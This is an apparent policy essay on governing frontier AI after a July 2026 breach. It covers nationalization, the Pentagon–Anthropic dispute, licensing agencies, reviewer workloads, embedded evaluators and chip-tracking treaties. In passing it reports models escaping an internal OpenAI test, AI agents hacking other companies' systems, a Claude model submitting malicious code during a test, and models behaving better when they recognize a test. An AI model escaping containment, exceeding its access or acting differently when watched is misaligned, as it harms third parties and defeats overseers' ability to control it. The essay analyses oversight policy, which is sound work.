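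The controls also applied to public release, which was the wrong stage to prevent the breach. The government had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI made it widely available on 9 July after talks about its safeguards. At about the same time, Sol and the prototype escaped from a test inside the company, where the safeguards for the public version weren't fully in place. CNAS wants the June order's voluntary testing to cover models that companies use internally, as do Covino and colleagues.

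### One incident in an election year

The breach counts against the simplest story about warning shots, in which an AI escapes and Congress promptly passes a law. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen after a deadly accident, because Hugging Face lost only some credentials, which is too little harm to expect a major change in American technology policy.

The timing was bad too. Legislators spent much of the autumn campaigning, and Kennedy had written off an ordinary bill before the vote. Four months is also a short time for Congress, which took about seventeen months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

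By the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had hacked other companies' systems. These reports, together with Mythos and the executives' calls for a slowdown, make it nearly impossible to isolate the July breach's effect. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge had told Kahn and Forlini that the breach might not prompt regulation in isolation, but that American regulators had now had several wake-up moments. If such moments do add up, historians may eventually credit the breach with a law passed in 2027 or 2028.

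The content of the response is a worse sign for the plans than its speed. Apart from the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar, the main measures would help officials learn about failures, check on companies or switch off a dangerous system. Those would be useful, and they are somewhat encouraging for plans that need only reporting and outside testing. But a worldwide halt would need officials who want AI to stop advancing, and even Moran, who sponsored two of the toughest serious bills, said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should".

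The new Congress will be a better test. Democrats will control both chambers, and Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. If Congress passes a shutdown or reporting law and Trump vetoes it, the president will have been the main obstacle. If Democratic leaders never bring one to a vote, the alarm of 2026 probably didn't matter enough to them.

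## What a government would need to take over AI development

Most of the bills that followed the Hugging Face breach would leave AI development in private hands, but Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the government to run the most important AI project itself. People usually call this nationalization, although The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the term "can obscure as much as it clarifies". A government can control much of what a company does without owning any of it, and holding shares can give it little control.

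### From contracts to ownership

The table runs roughly from the lightest form of control to the fullest.

| Form | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and security rules | Conditions on work it pays for, and on who may see secrets | The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic |
| Compulsory orders | Priority over other customers, or a ban on some sales | The June 2026 export controls on Claude Mythos |
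| Shareholding | A share of the profits, and sometimes votes | The American government's stake in Intel |
| Supervised merger | One project that pools the companies' staff and compute under official direction | Aschenbrenner's project |
| Outright ownership | The company itself, including the power to replace its managers | Britain's coal mines after 1947 |

The order is only rough, because an export ban can change what a company does overnight, while a shareholder with 10% may have almost no say. Since Trump returned to office, the US government has invested in nearly a dozen companies and pledged to take as much as 10% of the chipmaker Intel, according to the Miami Herald. But the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

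*Soft Nationalization* predicts that Washington will take more control of AI step by step as security worries grow. It calls the idea of a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive", citing the more than $1 trillion of private money already in the industry. The prediction of gradual control fits 2026 fairly well. The government used contracts and compulsory orders and discussed taking shares, but it didn't merge or buy any frontier developers.

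### Aschenbrenner's premises

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will decide wars, that private companies can't protect it from spies, that no private person should command it, and that regulators would be too slow to manage it. He concludes that the government will insist on taking charge once it understands this.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. That is still speculation, but Claude Mythos has shown that an AI company can build something that alarms security officials. A weapon's importance doesn't settle who should build it, though. Aschenbrenner himself points out that Boeing made the B-29 bomber, which cost more than the Manhattan Project, and that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. It is harder to separate making the parts from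 possessing the weapon with AI, because a company that trains a model has the finished product on its computers as soon as training ends.

Aschenbrenner's premise about security has better support. *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Outsiders can't check that, but OpenAI was slow to notice that its own models had escaped, so it might not notice a careful spy either. Governments have a poor record too. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and the hackers behind WannaCry used a tool that had leaked from the National Security Agency. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone makes a government project necessary. But security rules could provide most of what he asks for, such as vetting staff, guarding data centres and involving the intelligence agencies, while leaving the companies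 in charge of research.

Aschenbrenner would entrust command of AI to institutions that have lasted for centuries. He argues that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders keep the American military from seizing power, whereas AI companies' special governance structures failed their first test. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

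But some of those checks work because leaders need other people to cooperate. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner warns that a chief executive could stage a coup without help from employees, because AI would already have automated most of their jobs. A president with an obedient superintelligence would also need the cooperation of fewer generals. So his argument against private command also applies to presidential command, unless the project has checks that don't depend on people being able to refuse orders.

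Aschenbrenner concedes that regulation might be enough if AI develops slowly, but he expects a year in which the situation changes every week. In his example, officials get ambiguous safety results and must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen their model. An agency that has to publish a draft rule and wait for comments would be little use. But this argument depends heavily on his timeline, and Kannegieter argued in 2024 that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The government also has faster tools than ordinary regulation. The June export controls took Mythos off the market without the government having to run Anthropic.

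The events of 2026 support Aschenbrenner's forecast that officials would want some control over AI. He also forecast that they would want to run its development, but the accord that Trump signed in September left the companies to police themselves. Aschenbrenner expected the government to want this role by 2028, so he could still be right.

### Legal authority

A president who wanted to start such a project would probably look first to the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. That might give a government project priority access to data centres, as the White House plans in *AI 2027*. The act also gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate under government-sponsored agreements. It doesn't let the president seize a company. The original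 version allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

The Supreme Court set the main limit on a president's power to act without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, saying that the army needed the steel. Two months later the court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

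A president who seized OpenAI by decree would therefore probably lose in court. Congress could authorize a takeover, as it did in 1946 when it gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear materials, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay owners for what it took. Senator Bernie Sanders expects half the stock of the largest AI companies to be worth nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). At that valuation, buying all the stock would cost about $14 trillion, roughly twice what the federal government spends in a year. The cost is a good reason to expect contracts or a supervised merger instead of outright ownership.

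### Money, people and places

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or around $35 billion in today's money. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, more than eleven times as much, with much of it going to data centres. Early in 2026 they forecast about $650 billion for that year. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American economic output in its peak year, while the four companies' 2025 spending equalled about 1.3%.

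The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its height. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind probably employ fewer than 30,000 between them, not counting the people who build their data centres and chips. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built or ran factories for uranium and plutonium, and Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, received only about 4% of the money. In AI, too, far more of the money goes to chips and buildings than to researchers.

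The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails because the government would be taking over an existing industry. In 1942 there was no atomic bomb industry, so the government could create one and be its only customer. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Today's frontier AI developers have shareholders who expect enormous profits, and payments from customers all over the world help fund their next models. If a takeover cut off those customers, Congress would have to replace the revenue. The bomb also had a clear test, and on 16 July 1945 scientists in New Mexico saw within seconds that it worked. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligence is under control.

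A government would find it harder to recruit staff than to acquire buildings. Aschenbrenner wants a few hundred researchers to work under extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave, but they could refuse. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Researchers may also not side with the government. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, against the Pentagon, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

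Vetting is also slow. The Pentagon took 18 months to give Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Many leading AI researchers were born abroad, and the government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. Some researchers would still join out of patriotism or fear of China, and a project run through contractors could match their current pay. If AI does most of the research by then, the project might need far fewer researchers.

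The army built its secret sites on land it had bought or taken. An AI project could do the same, but connecting a new data centre to the grid can take years. Guarding existing ones would be quicker, although companies built many of them for ordinary customers and didn't design them to withstand a foreign army or intelligence service.

Somebody would also need clear authority to stop the work. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project so secretly that Truman, as vice president, wasn't told what it was for. Aschenbrenner wants Congress to know about a government AI project and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would function. Government control alone wouldn't make the project safe, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) makes a start on the problem by listing seven safety features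 for a project under direct government control.

### Shares without much control

In early June 2026 Trump said that giving the public a piece of the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing". Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1–5%, and that Trump and some industry leaders thought sharing the wealth would improve AI's image. OpenAI later proposed giving the government 5%. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby says that Altman wants Americans to share in AI's profits but may also be trying to win over the public or the government.

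Nothing firm had followed by the autumn. As of July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Trump told *TIME* "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

A small stake in an AI company would give the government little power to stop a dangerous training run, and might make it less willing to try. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow.

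Senator Bernie Sanders wants much more. His bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Mollenkamp (2026), *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. The government would then hold half of each company's equity. A seven-member commission would use its voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office. Half the votes would give it great influence over who sits on the boards, but shareholders don't normally vote on individual training runs.

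The commission would have concerns besides safety. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* lists public safety as one of five goals, alongside worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The fund would also pay out 5% of its value each year, which Sanders estimates at about $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for every American if all of it went to direct payments. A commissioner's vote to halt AI development could cut those payments. Sanders has separately proposed a ban on superintelligence, so he isn't relying on the shares alone.

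In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public stakes for their "civic dividends". Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization. Mollenkamp thought the bill was unlikely to become law under Republicans. Even if the new Congress passed it, Trump could veto it.

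### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic is a better test of state control, because officials were trying to make a frontier developer do something it didn't want to. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

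On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He also threatened to treat the company as essential to national security instead, and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed within days. On 4 March a Pentagon official who had just called the company an unacceptable threat emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the contract, saying "we are very close here". By April agencies were discussing how to use Mythos.

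The courts have split, partly because the government relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and denied the company a fair process. She noted that once Anthropic's models are running on Pentagon systems, the company can't access, alter or shut them down. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for the administration.

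In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

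The dispute shows that the government can badly hurt a frontier developer, but it isn't good evidence that the government can direct one. Officials shut Anthropic out of a large market without getting it to give up its two restrictions. They threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did. Using it would have raised the awkward legal question of whether Claude without restrictions was a product Anthropic already offered. Hegseth could do without Anthropic because, as he told the company, he had many other vendors.

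Officials wanted fewer limits on AI's use and were not trying to make it safer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the best case for the Pentagon, that an army can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military operations. This worry about who decides is reasonable and resembles Aschenbrenner's argument about command. But a plan that relies on state control to slow AI down works only if the government wants to slow it down, and in this case it was the company that asked for restraint.

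### Would a government project be safer?

The dispute also shows how a takeover could concentrate power. A company that objects to surveillance can refuse a contract, but if the government ran the only project, there would be no independent supplier that could refuse. Aschenbrenner would answer that private control is worse, since voters can't remove a chief executive, and that Americans don't restrain the military by giving several companies their own nuclear weapons. This is a persuasive argument for public oversight, but a less persuasive one for putting development, military use and oversight under the same president.

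Other critics doubt that the government would be competent. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* cites OECD reports which found that political interference in state-owned companies blurs responsibility and reduces efficiency. The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped companies produce Covid vaccines within a year, are counterexamples, but both relied heavily on private contractors and had a goal that everyone involved understood. An AI project would have to build superintelligence quickly and also be willing to stop, and officials would struggle to reward their staff for both.

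A merger would at least end the race between American companies. Aschenbrenner argues that a combined project could use some of its lead over China to work on safety, which no company can easily do while its rivals keep going. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that he puts national security first and never adequately considers a pause, and his project would indeed exist largely to beat China. Its director might have the legal power to halt a training run for three months, but would have to justify the delay to Congress while the country was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the project.

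## What a licensing regime would need

A government that doesn't want to run AI development can still require companies to get its approval. Licensing lets companies keep their laboratories and profits, so it costs far less than a takeover. But it requires officials who can examine a model that its developers don't fully understand and decide within weeks or months whether to refuse it a license.

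### What the proposals would let a regulator do

Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, set out how such licences might work in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They thought licences would be excessive for the models of the time but might become justified if models could threaten public safety on a large scale. A deployment licence would resemble the approval of a new medicine. A development licence would apply earlier and might require a company to protect its models from theft and assess the risks before each training run.

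Besides creating a new American agency, ControlAI would turn the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, into a licensing regulator for Britain. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* instead recommends an independent technical body with no regulatory role. Companies may well share more with a body that can't punish them, but it couldn't stop a release.

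OpenAI no longer asks for a licensing agency. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release, but the evaluator could only recommend changes. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews the blueprint line by line and concludes that this limit makes "mandatory" closer to "advisory".

Eight days later, Anthropic went further in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models. The accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) lists penalties that governments could adopt, including fines, a ban on releasing further models until a company corrects a violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It says that governments could start with something lighter. Neither company proposes a licence in the strict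 sense, because neither would make a developer wait for a regulator's approval.

### One licence from start to finish

Suppose Congress passes a licensing law and puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models that companies volunteer, in charge of it. (The administration recently changed the office's name to include "Super Intelligence".) A company then wants to release a new model.

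The agency first has to decide whether the law covers a model. To do that, it needs the power to demand training records and engineers who can check them. Training compute is a convenient first filter because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* points out, regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. Anthropic would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

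Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock recount that within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its leading system. They would let an agency update the definition, since amending a statute takes much longer. According to the Carnegie Endowment, powerful systems now also combine several models with other software, so a company might build a dangerous system from parts that each fall below the threshold.

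Next, the company submits its application, which includes its own test results, its safety plan and an account of how it protects the model from theft. Lawyers and security specialists have to check these documents, and they need a right to see them unredacted. The obvious risk is that the company leaves something out. Khan notes that under OpenAI's blueprint the company would write the safety framework and the report, and also decide what to withhold from the public. Anthropic would prohibit misleading statements, but that wouldn't expose a danger the company had never tested for.

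Testing needs the rarest staff, including biologists, hackers and machine-learning engineers. The agency must also have secure computers, classified information about weapons and access to versions of the model without its safeguards. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says testers have to experiment with the software around a model to find out the most it can do, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning. Khan finds no accepted way to measure two of the dangers in OpenAI's blueprint, loss of control and AI that improves itself. Models can also recognize a test and behave better during it.

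Testing can itself cause harm. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute that Winter directs, reports that by late August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had disclosed a serious failure to contain an AI agent. The AI Security Institute later reported that a Claude model had submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of its tests. So even the best-funded government testers have trouble testing safely.

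Someone then has to decide from the results whether to grant a licence. Under the standard aircraft regulators use, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI has no comparable standard, so the decision depends on the judgement of senior scientists and on whether politicians interfere.

In June 2026 the government issued an export order against Anthropic's Fable without a process for making such decisions. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch* that the order followed a report to officials who had taken no part in earlier safety tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but was not subject to such an order. Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting, also finds that neither of two leading bills in Congress requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before its release.

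CAISI would be poorly placed to make this decision independently. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, that the next resigned after a few months, and that the centre has stopped publishing its test reports. Its officials now report informally to a White House office, and according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned to move three senior ones there. Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. But the change would also make it harder for the centre to refuse a licence to a company the president likes, or to grant one to a company the president doesn't.

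A licence will usually come with conditions. The agency might at first limit a model to vetted users, such as the defenders of critical infrastructure, as Sexton suggests, or require the company to watch for misuse. The agency needs engineers who know which safeguards work. It also needs legal power to change the conditions later, because they can fail when customers connect the model to new tools or the company upgrades it. The European Union already has trouble saying when a modified model counts as a new one.

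After release, the agency depends on incident reports and inspections. Anthropic would give companies 15 days to report a serious incident, but the rule would need a definition of "serious". Khan cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks as a precedent, but four years later it still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Monitoring hardly works for open models, because the developer can't see how people use their copies. The developer can't take the copies back either, so the decision to release is final.

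To punish a breach, a regulator needs investigators, litigators and the power to suspend the licence. Anthropic wants fines to rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. One option in its framework would make the agency go to court before imposing any penalty, with temporary orders for emergencies. This would protect companies from arbitrary officials but could be slow. Suspension also becomes less credible as more people rely on a model, because the company would know that a regulator might hesitate to switch off a system that hospitals and banks use every hour.

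### Reviewers and workload

The table compares today's AI bodies with agencies that license other dangerous products. The figures for the older agencies are rounded and date from the mid-2020s.

| Body | Power over a new product | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Tests AI models by agreement | Money for about 43 technical posts at most | $10–15 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests AI models by agreement | More than 100 technical staff | About $80 million |
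| EU AI Office | Can demand information, fine companies and restrict models, but doesn't approve them beforehand | About 125, many on other work | About €46 million at its launch |
| Food and Drug Administration (US) | Approves medicines before sale | More than 15,000, including food and devices | About $7 billion |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US) | Licenses reactors before construction and operation | About 2,800 | About $950 million |
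| Federal Aviation Administration (US), safety office | Certifies aircraft before they carry passengers | About 7,000 | About $1.8 billion |

The older agencies regulate far more products, so AI regulators don't need to match their size. The nuclear commission has roughly 30 staff for each operating American reactor. The same ratio would give about 150 staff for the five or so American frontier developers.

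A rough calculation with invented numbers gives a similar result. Suppose five companies each submit four models a year, and each model takes 30 reviewer-months of work: 3 to check the application, 16 to test for four kinds of danger, 5 to judge the results and set conditions, and 6 to monitor the model in its first year. The twenty models would then take 600 reviewer-months. If each reviewer works ten months a year after holidays and training, the agency would need 60 reviewers.

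The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and the full cost of a technical post at about $350,000. CAISI's whole budget would therefore pay for about 43 technical staff. Half of them, working on licences, could handle seven models a year. The institute thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year for the work it already has. On the same assumptions, that budget would cover 40 models a year.

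The money is therefore easy to find by government standards. Industry fees pay for nearly all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget and about half of the Food and Drug Administration's. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

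Deadlines make a shortage of reviewers more dangerous. If all five companies applied in the same week and the agency had two months to decide, 21 reviewers could do 42 of the 120 reviewer-months of work needed before release. That would be enough to finish one model and most of a second. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the companies could release the four unfinished models without penalty because the government had missed its deadline.

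American drug law once had a similar rule. Under a 1938 act, an application to sell a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the government objected. In 1960 and 1961 a reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval.

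An agency with no deadline can also do harm. The nuclear commission took about three and a half years to finish its technical review of one small reactor design, and frontier models become outdated in months. Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension when it runs out of time, which seems a sensible compromise if Congress also pays for enough reviewers.

AI might do some of the reviewing. LawAI suggests that some rules could take effect only once an AI system can check compliance accurately and cheaply, for example for no more than $10,000 per model. That would reduce the paperwork, but people would still have to probe models for unexpected dangers. The agency would also need to trust the AI doing the checking, which might well come from a company the agency regulates.

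### Learning from the companies

Even a well-funded regulator would learn most of what it knows about frontier AI from the companies that build it, because they have the models, the records of past failures and most of the people who understand them. This makes it hard for officials to notice what a company has left out.

A much stronger agency has failed to solve the same problem. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX airliner for the Federal Aviation Administration. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about a new flight-control system. That system contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The agency had thousands of safety staff and decades of experience with aircraft, whereas an AI regulator would start almost from nothing.

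Khan worries most about who designs the tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI write the methods for measuring AI self-improvement, but in collaboration with the developers and using their measurements. This would give developers influence over what counts as dangerous, since that depends largely on how the test is defined. Khan accepts that the agency needs the companies' help, but wants it to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them.

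Hiring people from the companies would help, but the ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $195,000, and Winter and Bullock note that private offers can be orders of magnitude higher. Recruits may expect to return to the industry, so Khan wants cooling-off periods and rules that bar staff from handling a former employer's case. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre, which could pay more than an ordinary agency.

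A newer remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

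These evaluators can see things that a company might leave out of an application, such as how staff use an unreleased model or what they disagree about, so they are the best answer so far to the information problem. But Anthropic's comparison with the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks is only partly right, because those examiners work for the government and have legal authority, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

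Giving inspectors access doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what they find, either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses and had the power to intervene, but didn't use it forcefully enough. METR's staff could find a serious problem at Anthropic, and there might be nobody they could report it to who was able and willing to stop the company.

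Congress could give private auditors a formal role. Under the FRONTIER Act, as Sexton describes it, licensed auditors would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce about an imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton warns that auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees might approve too much. Anthropic acknowledges that companies could shop around for the most lenient auditor, and suggests that the government rate auditors and assign highly rated ones at random.

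Private auditors can build state capacity if officials see the raw results and can repeat some of the tests, which gives the government knowledge and extra help in busy months. Officials who receive only a certificate learn little, and the auditors may hire the few experts the government needed. Winter and Bullock favour private auditing in principle but say that a capable public office would still have to license and supervise the auditors. Khan adds that governments usually turn to private assessors when there are too many products to check, which isn't the case with about five developers. For now, the case for a government testing team supported by private auditors looks stronger.

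### Models that never leave the company

A licence for release doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype in OpenAI's July breach. In *AI 2027*, the most dangerous AI works inside OpenBrain, mainly speeding up AI research, and even a strict release licence would not have restricted that work.

Licensing might put officials further behind the companies they regulate. If approval takes six months, a company has a reason to spend that time using its best model to build the next one. Officials would then be examining a model already well behind the one in the laboratory.

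The companies' proposals only partly cover internal use of their models. Under OpenAI's blueprint, public release would trigger the government's evaluation, though separate periodic assessments by outside organizations would also cover internal use. Anthropic's risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones it sells, but at first only every six months. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called in August for greater visibility into internal use, mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the Institute for Progress proposes that Congress require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automating AI research.

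Anderljung and colleagues saw the gap in 2023 and suggested licensing development as well. They pointed out that American inventors need a special certificate to test experimental aircraft, and that laboratories must register with the government and accept inspections before keeping certain dangerous germs. ControlAI's training licence follows the same logic. Lawfare describes another design, in which a company gets one licence before development begins and must meet further requirements throughout training and release to keep it.

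When training begins, there is no model to test, so the regulator can judge only the company's security, plans and record. The model may become dangerous months later, partway through training or after staff connect it to new tools. To catch that, the regulator would need inspectors who work inside the company, as METR's staff do, but who answer to the government and can order a halt.

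## What a global limit on computing power would need

A licensing agency can regulate only the developers in its own country. MIRI's draft treaty and *AI 2040: Plan A* would bind developers everywhere, mainly by tracking AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run AI. Both plans count chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that costs roughly $30,000–40,000 and can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

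### Why chips?

Anyone who has an algorithm or a finished model can copy it, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and plug in, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory the chips need.

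Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. MIRI considers chips a very promising means of control because their supply chain is so brittle, but much less promising if it expands before governments act.

Chips are harder to police than bomb material in one respect. An inspector who finds undeclared weapons-grade uranium knows something is wrong, but one who finds 50,000 AI chips can't tell from that alone whether they are running a customer-service chatbot or training a dangerous model. Governments would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

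The two plans would use this control differently.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP, and allowed only with approval above 10²² | Allowed under a capability ceiling that rises over time |
| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | Falls under the same ceiling |
| Chips | Owners must keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site | Nearly all AI chips go to sites that both powers can audit |
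| Research | Bans or monitors work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train | Companies must publish their algorithms |

### From the factory to the inspection

Enforcement would start with new chips, which inspectors would record at the factory and track to an approved data centre. Under MIRI's draft, sales between members would be approved by default, and sales to anyone else would be refused by default. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI rules. Either arrangement would give countries a reason to join.

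Astral Codex Ten calls this step easy because the important companies are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and would bargain over technology and security guarantees. Taiwan would be especially difficult because China, one of the treaty's two leaders, claims it as territory. MIRI's draft suggests that Taiwan accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

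Next, governments would have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity use, satellite images and interviews with technicians. Under MIRI's draft they would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and move it to a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters would send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

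The limit of 16 chips is far below what foreign intelligence agencies could reliably detect. According to the draft's notes, sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and sites with 10,000 can probably be found, but it is uncertain whether sites with 1,000 can be. At MIRI's assumed efficiency, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, while 10,000 would need little more than a day. For sites with between 16 and 10,000 chips, the treaty would depend heavily on each government policing its own citizens honestly.

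Inspectors would then check how owners use the declared chips. Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

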